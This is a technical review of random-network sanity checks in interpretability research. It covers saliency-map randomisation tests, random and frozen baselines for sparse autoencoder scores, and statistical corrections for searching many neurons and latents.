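Researchers have argued since 2018 about random-network baselines for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for an image classifier's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain a trained network should change if the network's weights are randomised. They randomised several image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output down, and compared each new map with the original.

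| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | The same idea, applied to the last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value | Outline remained, signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient between a reference image and the real one, times the difference between them | Outline remained, signs changed |
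| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, but with negative values replaced by zero on the way back through the network | Hardly any change |
| Guided GradCAM | Guided backpropagation times GradCAM | Hardly any change |

The maps from guided backpropagation also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

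For the two middle methods, the rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps stayed high, while the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. A blank pixel has a value of zero, so its product with any gradient is zero, and the maps from two unrelated networks will match at every blank pixel. These matches inflate the correlation between absolute values just as inactive latents do. If the signs on the other pixels are random, the signed correlation is still about zero.

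In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Such a null network has trained weights, but they don't capture the real relation between images and labels. Gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

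Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods failing these tests can't help with tasks such as debugging a model. Critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the network but questioned whether the tests measured this properly.

### Does the result depend on the task?

The digit is the only object in a standard picture of a handwritten digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a good map of a random network might too. Any similarity between the two maps would then be due more to the picture than to the method.

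Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the relevant object.

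This is good evidence that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network entirely, but weaker evidence that it is as sensitive as the plain gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld relied mainly on example images. They also conclude that the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between the two methods, since both pass once the task is fair.

The test's result also depends on the type of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test with integrated gradients on an image classifier and on a BERT model trained to classify sentiment. For images, leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the similarity between the original and randomised maps. For text, the maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication. Each token's value is the sum of its scores over hundreds of embedding dimensions, so positive and negative scores largely cancel, which removes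 most of the input's pattern.

### Noise passes the test

The test rewards low similarity between maps, and random noise has very low similarity to anything. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, a common measure of the similarity of two images. For maps A and B, one factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

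where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero. With typical values of C = 0.0009 and a variance of 0.05 for each map, the factor is then about 0.009, which is nearly the best possible result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass easily. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

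Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the plain gradient may have done well in the original test partly because of this noise, rather than because its maps reflect the weights. Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. Blurring has a weakness too, because it produces images unlike those the network saw in training, so neither ranking is decisive.

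### The order of randomisation

Randomising layers from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues confirmed this by randomising the upper layers of a classifier and finding that water, grass and other uniform areas remained irrelevant.

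Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove a result for a single neuron with random weights and two groups of inputs, one at least K times as active as the other. The probability that the weaker group matches a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most the upper tail beyond K of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. If the groups are the same size and K is 10, this is

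1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

So the regions that dominated the map before randomisation will usually dominate it afterwards.

Some networks have connections that bypass a layer, as the residual stream does in a transformer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its output scores for the 1,000 image classes stayed closely correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should therefore hardly change, but it would then fail the randomisation test.

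Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, and advise against using it to rank methods that pass.

### Two repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) accept most of these criticisms and propose two new versions of the test. Both keep the signs of the scores and avoid starting at the output.

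The first version randomises the network from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, which removes much of the noise. As the critics predicted, gradient methods did worse under this version. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so the noise that averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the gap.

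The second version randomises the whole network and doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A map of a trained network should be fairly simple, with a few important regions, while a map of a random network should be more disordered. The score is the relative increase in entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. A method that draws random dots scores about zero because its maps are equally disordered for both networks, and an edge detector does too because its maps are identical. This fixes the problem with noise, but it assumes that explanations of a random network are more complex. That assumption could fail for a faithful map if the trained network used many parts of the image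 and the random one responded mainly to a single bright area.

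## Random baselines for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the network it describes are both trained, so researchers can randomise either one. Training an SAE on a network with random weights tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. Fixing part of the SAE at random values, while leaving the network unchanged, tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. Several popular scores changed much less than expected under one or both tests.

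### Training and scoring an SAE

An SAE turns an activation vector h into latent activations z, and then into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc determines when each latent is active. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with an added penalty that keeps the number of active latents low.

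SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function σ. A ReLU SAE replaces negative values with zero and relies on the penalty for sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.

The SAE training objective doesn't reward interpretability, so researchers have to measure it afterwards. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures into a benchmark that many later papers use. The table shows four common scores and the value each would have if the SAE were useless.

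| Score | What it measures | Useless SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the mean activation | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | How often a language model, given a description of a latent, correctly predicts which passages activate it | 0.5 if half the passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one latent (or few) that differs most between two classes of text | About 0.5 |
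| Causal editing | The average of two rates, cause and isolation | About 0.5 |

In the RAVEL test of causal editing, researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy a learned selection of latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and put the decoded result back into the network. Cause is how often the network then places Paris in Japan. Isolation is how often its other answers, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. An edit that does nothing has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so its score, the average of the two, is 0.5.

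The baseline score for automated interpretability depends on the mix of test passages. SAEBench tests each latent on ten random passages and four that activate it. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

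| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Original | Original |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Redrawn | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the same mean and variance |
| Redrawn, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Original |
| Noise control | Original | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

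In the noise control, a word such as "small" has a different vector each time it appears, so the network can't use the vector to identify the word. This control shows how the scores behave when activations carry no consistent information about the text.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored their explanations by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens fit an explanation. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. Explained variance was much closer between trained and randomised versions than between either and the noise control.

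The redrawn versions resembled the trained network more closely than the initial version did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because redrawing preserved the size of the weights, which can change a great deal during training. A researcher who used only the initial checkpoint as a baseline might therefore attribute a difference in scale to learning.

Automated interpretability scores also seem insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents per activation dimension instead of 64, and four active at a time instead of 32. It explained clearly less variance but had similar scores.

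A reply to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the finding but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline. The pipeline does have flaws. For example, Chen found that the layout of stored fuzzing items can reveal the answers. But such a leak can't be the main explanation here, because it would also have raised the noise control's score.

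### Why random networks give interpretable latents

The likeliest reason is that many latents respond to a single word, and random layers preserve word identity. Suppose an activation is a sparse combination of directions, h = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies h by a matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so an SAE trained on the output can find the same sparse pattern as one trained on the input.

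Real layers are nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network. SAEs could reconstruct its outputs with few active latents even when its inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Their examples also show how a simple latent can get a sophisticated description. In its top three examples, one latent from a network with redrawn weights was active only on the word "small". The language model described it as "Adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts or objects" described by their size. Another latent was active on "tasks", and its description mentioned responsibilities and jobs in an organisation. Both explanations are too broad, but a test of the first will not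 detect this unless it includes other size adjectives, such as "large".

### A measure of abstractness

Heap and colleagues expected latents from a trained network to be more abstract than those from a randomized one. As a rough measure of abstractness, they used how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. They took the share of the latent's total activation that falls on each token in its top examples and computed the entropy of these shares, as Hedström and colleagues did for the scores in a saliency map.

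A latent active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. It stayed lower in the randomised networks, even in the version with trained embeddings, so the embeddings alone were not enough to produce the pattern.

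Entropy is not a usable score by itself, because the noise control had consistently high entropy. A latent that fires on unrelated tokens can have high entropy without being abstract. Comparing entropy and fuzzing scores together is more informative. The noise control's latents had poor explanations, and latents in the randomised networks were usually harder to explain the higher their entropy was. Only the trained network had a group of latents with both high entropy and good explanations. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it identifies a difference between the networks that the average fuzzing score does not show.

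### Scores that separate trained and random networks

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison between the trained Pythia-1B and its initial checkpoint, using layer 10 SAEs with about 16,000 latents. Several of their scores depend on human labels.

| Score | Higher for | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trained, by a wide margin | Probes without an SAE also did better on the trained model |
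| Spurious correlation removal | Trained, by a wide margin | Depends on how accurate the model's probes are to begin with |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | Trained, by a wide margin | A random model's predictions contain little to preserve |
| Automated interpretability | Trained, slightly | Used detection instead of fuzzing |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Random | Probes on the random model started from a lower accuracy |

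Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. It ablates the latents associated with that cue and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents associated with one class and measures whether the classifier for that class worsens more than the classifiers for other classes.

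Sparse probing gives the clearest evidence in this comparison, but not all of the difference between the trained and random models is due to the SAEs. A probe on the full activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so the trained model's activations were easier to classify even without an SAE. On the random model, SAE latents did no better than individual dimensions of the residual stream, and sometimes worse. Because this second comparison is within one network, it is stronger evidence that the SAE needs a trained network to be useful.

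The two ablation scores deserve less weight. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) repeated SAEBench's measurements on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared them with the known quality of synthetic SAEs, and checked whether they could distinguish stages of training. Both ablation scores failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and the paper advises against using either. So neither the random model's higher score for targeted probe perturbation nor the trained model's higher score for spurious correlation removal is good evidence for or against SAEs.

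Random networks also do badly when a researcher looks for specified concepts without an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features from a network's raw dimensions. The method's average score was 0.801 on a trained Qwen model and 0.608 on a random copy. The corresponding scores were 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral. With a threshold of 0.75, the method found none of 175 features in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers. It used only one random copy of each model, so the variation between copies is unknown.

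### Do the same latents reappear?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used the random-network baseline for a different kind of score. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some latent in the other SAE was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

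On the trained GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer latents were stable and most were unstable, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automated interpretability did not reveal this difference, since latents from the random network could still get high scores.

The collapse is a little surprising if random networks mostly produce single-word latents, because the words are the same for every SAE. Different SAEs may have learned latents for different words, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents.

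Stability is also somewhat related to function. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction. They made the sets of unstable latents four times as large because those latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The latents' descriptions also differed, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

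But an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise, because the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space even though their individual directions differed. Just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, SAEs with different starting values may learn different directions that describe much the same region.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each ordinary SAE had three restricted counterparts:

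- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when each latent is active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what activates each latent are random and never change. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

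The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents per token, averaged over three random seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
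|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which was poor at editing. The editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. The interpretability figure probably also comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose mean score in the main text is 0.88. Using the strongest baseline for each score is a sensible precaution when claiming that a trained SAE beats all of them, but it exaggerates the case that a random SAE does as well as a trained one.

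### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is partly trained. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its start s can be written as

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to s. Training can choose u freely, so a latent could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature of the network. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

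Korznikov and colleagues defend this baseline with a calculation. A given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. The soft-frozen SAE therefore has practically no chance of representing the feature exactly, but one of its latents can still align strongly with it.

Their results suggest that small changes in direction matter. When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, each direction could turn by at most 18 degrees. Explained variance was then 0.691, compared with 0.430 for a decoder frozen at uniformly random directions, and the editing score was 0.681, compared with 0.562. A little training of the directions produced most of the improvement. But an SAE whose directions are still mostly random can evidently edit well, so a high editing score doesn't prove that the directions are right.

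The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a baseline. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder here is fully trained. For the version in the table, Korznikov and colleagues also drew the decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions contain some information about the network. That information didn't always help, since a JumpReLU SAE with uniformly random directions scored 0.702 for probing, almost the same as the fully trained 0.704.

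For scores based on activation patterns, the frozen encoder is the stricter null, and it did clearly worse than the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy was 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for probing raw dimensions of the same layer. The fully trained SAE was modestly better than both, at 0.721.

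### Reading the gaps

Differences between raw scores look small partly because guessing scores 0.5 on two of the measures, so subtracting 0.5 gives a better sense of the effect size. At layer 12, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing in probing, but only 25% of its advantage over a useless edit. The frozen encoder kept about 62% and 64%, respectively.

The editing results from the other two layers are hardly informative because even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 at Gemma's layer 19 and 0.53 on Llama. One frozen SAE on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet still scored 0.485 for editing. Before drawing conclusions from a small gap between trained and baseline SAEs, researchers should check that the trained SAE does much better than a useless one.

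Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the fully trained SAEs scored significantly better than the frozen ones. They did in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish that the SAEs are equal, because three seeds per SAE are too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. At layer 12, for example, the soft-frozen decoder's probing accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.035 across seeds.

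### Synthetic data with known features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. In one version of the data every feature was equally common, while in the other a few were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and the correct number of active latents. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8.

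When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When most features were rare, both explained 71%, but BatchTopK recovered only 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU only 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common. A random direction in 100 dimensions has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, so these recoveries are genuine.

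The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presented this as a failure of SAEs in general. The ICML abstract, under the same title, narrows the claim to three of four designs. The fourth, TopK, was much better at recovering the true features. Its success is a useful positive control because it shows that the task was possible and that the other designs failed for reasons specific to them.

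TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated synthetic features. The score is each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, averaged over all true features.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

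The first three SAEs reconstruct the data about equally well but differ considerably in how closely they match the true features. The similarity score needs a baseline too, since the closest of thousands of random directions will slightly resemble any feature. In the 100-dimensional data above, the closest of 3,200 random directions would have an average cosine of about a third with a true feature.

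These results depend heavily on the number of features per dimension. Heap and colleagues used artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, and ReLU SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly at the right penalty. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension instead of two, to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in practical SAEs. Nobody knows the ratio of true features to dimensions in a language model.

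A low recovery rate can also mean that individual directions are the wrong thing to count. Gerasimov and colleagues built data with 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered the plane, but not the 20 directions within it, and a latent from that group reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time.

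### A critique of scores or of SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Heap and colleagues likewise say that their results don't show that SAEs fail to capture what a trained network has learned. This caution is justified, because if a score can't distinguish a good SAE from a bad one, neither a high score nor the lack of a gap from the random baseline is evidence of whether the SAE succeeded.

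On Gemma, the frozen versions of TopK did about as well as the fully trained one, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real networks. But TopK may also find real features in Gemma that the scores don't reflect. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by running the frozen baselines on synthetic data, where they could check whether SAEs that recover very different numbers of features still get similar scores.

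For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds, and reporting the gap for each score. This protocol covers an SAE's average quality, but many published claims are about one striking latent. Researchers usually pick that latent from tens of thousands, so a fair comparison uses the most striking latent found by an equally thorough search of a random baseline.

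## Correcting for the number of neurons, layers and features searched

Searching through many candidates can produce a striking result from noise. Suppose a researcher takes 50 principal components from each of BERT's 12 layers and correlates all of them with sentiment labels. That makes 600 tests, so about 30 components will have p < 0.05 even if none is related to sentiment. The apparent traces of sentiment in the random BERT arose this way, and Méloux and colleagues deliberately left the p-values uncorrected.

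*The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives two formulas for N independent tests at threshold α: the expected number of false positives is Nα, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With 600 tests at 0.05, that probability differs from 1 by less than one trillionth.

The best result of such a search also looks convincing by itself. With 300 sentences, a single correlation must exceed about 0.11 in absolute value to reach p < 0.05. The largest of 600 independent chance correlations is typically about 0.19, which has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.001.

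### Choices that add to the search

Researchers often report fewer tests than they could have reported. A researcher might try 12 layers, three token positions, four probe penalties, three metrics and five prompt wordings, for a total of 2,160 analyses, and may report only the best one, as a single test. Many of these analyses give similar results, so the search raises the chance of a false positive less than 2,160 independent tests would, but it still needs a correction.

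A choice counts towards the search only if it depends on the labels or the score. For example, keeping the 500 latents that best separate the classes counts, but keeping the 500 most active latents before looking at any labels does not.

Deciding when to stop collecting data is also a form of search. If a researcher checks for p < 0.05 at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first success, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%. For intervention experiments, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a half-width of 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 interventions, compared with 4.3 for an interval whose sample size is fixed in advance. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variance of the scores made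 certifying a result 10 to 30 times more efficient.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a researcher tests eight latents and sorts their p-values from lowest to highest. The table compares each p-value with its limit under three common corrections, each applied at the 0.05 level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
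| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
| Latents selected | 6 (uncorrected) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests and applies the result to every p-value. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and only the lowest p-value passes.

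Holm's procedure compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.001 and 0.007 pass, but 0.015 fails, so all larger p-values fail too. Holm's procedure always selects at least as many results as Bonferroni.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with the largest p-value and works up the list, comparing the p-value at each rank j with a limit of (j/8) × 0.05. The researcher stops at the first p-value within its limit, then selects that latent and every latent with a smaller p-value. Here the search stops at rank 5, because 0.030 is below 0.03125. The latent at rank 4 also counts as significant, even though its p-value of 0.028 is above its own limit of 0.025.

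Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the selected results. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, so a list of 100 latents selected at an FDR of 0.05 may contain more or fewer than five false positives.

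Which error rate to control depends on the claim. If a paper is about one remarkable latent, a single false positive would invalidate its main claim, so the family-wise error rate is appropriate. If the aim is to list candidates for further experiments, a few false leads do little harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg will usually find many more of the real ones.

Confidence intervals also need correcting. Asiaee points out that an ordinary interval is too optimistic for the best of K components. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. With 1,000 interventions per head, the simple fixed-sample interval has a half-width of 4.3 points for a head chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction for all 144 heads increases the half-width to 6.6 points, and reducing it to 4.3 again would take about 2.3 times as many interventions.

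### Dependence between neurons

Activations are often correlated across neurons and across neighbouring layers, which share most of the residual stream. Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid under any dependence between tests, but they can become much too strict. If a search covered 600 copies of one neuron, there would be only one distinct test, but Bonferroni would still require p ≤ 0.05/600.

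The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee depends on how the tests are related. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, proved that it holds for independent tests and for a form of positive dependence, in which a high score on one test makes high scores on the others more likely. Neurons don't always meet this condition. In a TopK SAE, for example, only a fixed number of latents can be active at once, so some of them are negatively related.

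Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version that is valid however the tests depend on one another. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 2.7 for eight tests and 7 for 600. In the example above, only the lowest p-value would remain significant. Researchers seldom use this version because it is strict, and the ordinary procedure is usually accurate enough for a first screening.

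Dependence between tests makes false positives cluster, even when the average error rate is correct. A chance correlation in one neuron will also appear in every neuron that closely tracks the first, so 20 significant neurons that behave alike may amount to one piece of evidence.

### Too few shuffles

A permutation test with B shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so these corrections can require many shuffles. With 600 tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05/600, or 0.000083, which takes at least 11,999 shuffles. Testing every latent in an SAE with 32,768 latents would take at least 655,359. With fewer shuffles, no latent could pass, however strong its relation to the labels.

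Null scores from random networks are even more limited in number because each network takes a lot of work to analyse. With 100 random networks, no result can remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than five tests. Testing 12 layers separately would take 239 random networks.

Benjamini-Hochberg needs fewer shuffles if many of the candidates are real. With 600 tests and 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is also the limit for the 12th-smallest p-value. Components that beat every shuffle therefore pass if there are at least twelve of them, or if enough other components also have low p-values.

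### Repeating the whole search in every shuffle

A better solution is to compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle:

1. Score all 600 components with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once and score all 600 components with the same shuffled labels.
3. Keep only the highest of these scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each component, count the shuffles whose highest score was at least as high as that component's real score. Add 1 and divide by B + 1.

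The resulting p-value already includes the correction, so 999 shuffles are enough whether there are 600 components or 32,768. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains why this controls the family-wise error rate. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest score among the useless candidates passes the threshold, so the threshold should come from the distribution of the highest score.

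This test also accounts for correlations between neurons. Each shuffle leaves the activations intact, so neurons that are correlated in the real data are equally correlated in the null. With 300 sentences and 600 independent components, the highest absolute correlation exceeds about 0.225 in 5% of shuffles, which makes 0.225 the significance threshold. If strong correlations left the equivalent of only 100 independent components, the threshold would fall to about 0.20, whereas a Bonferroni correction would keep it at about 0.225.

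The scores have to be on a comparable scale across latents. If the score is a difference in mean activation, one latent with very large activations may have the maximum score in nearly every shuffle and hide real effects in the others. Correlations avoid most of this problem. Another option is to divide each latent's score by its standard deviation across shuffles.

A 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues looked for "universal neurons", which recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another. A search over thousands of neurons will always find some match, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's activations. Each neuron's score was the first maximum minus the second. Only 1% to 5% of neurons, depending on the model, counted as universal.

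In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from those for random pictures, which gives a direction for the concept. For the class "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small move in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Any set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They then tested whether the mean TCAV score differed from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction. But all the runs used the same concept pictures, so they were not independent observations, and adding more runs could make a tiny difference significant without adding any evidence about stripes.

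### Selecting on one part of the data and testing on another

The simplest remedy is to search one part of the data freely, choose a single candidate, and test it on data not used to choose it. Only one test remains, so it needs no correction. Using the same data for both steps is called circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a researcher who sees no overall change in firing rates and then groups neurons by their baseline activity. The low group appears to increase and the high group to decrease, but noise alone would produce this pattern because extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones.

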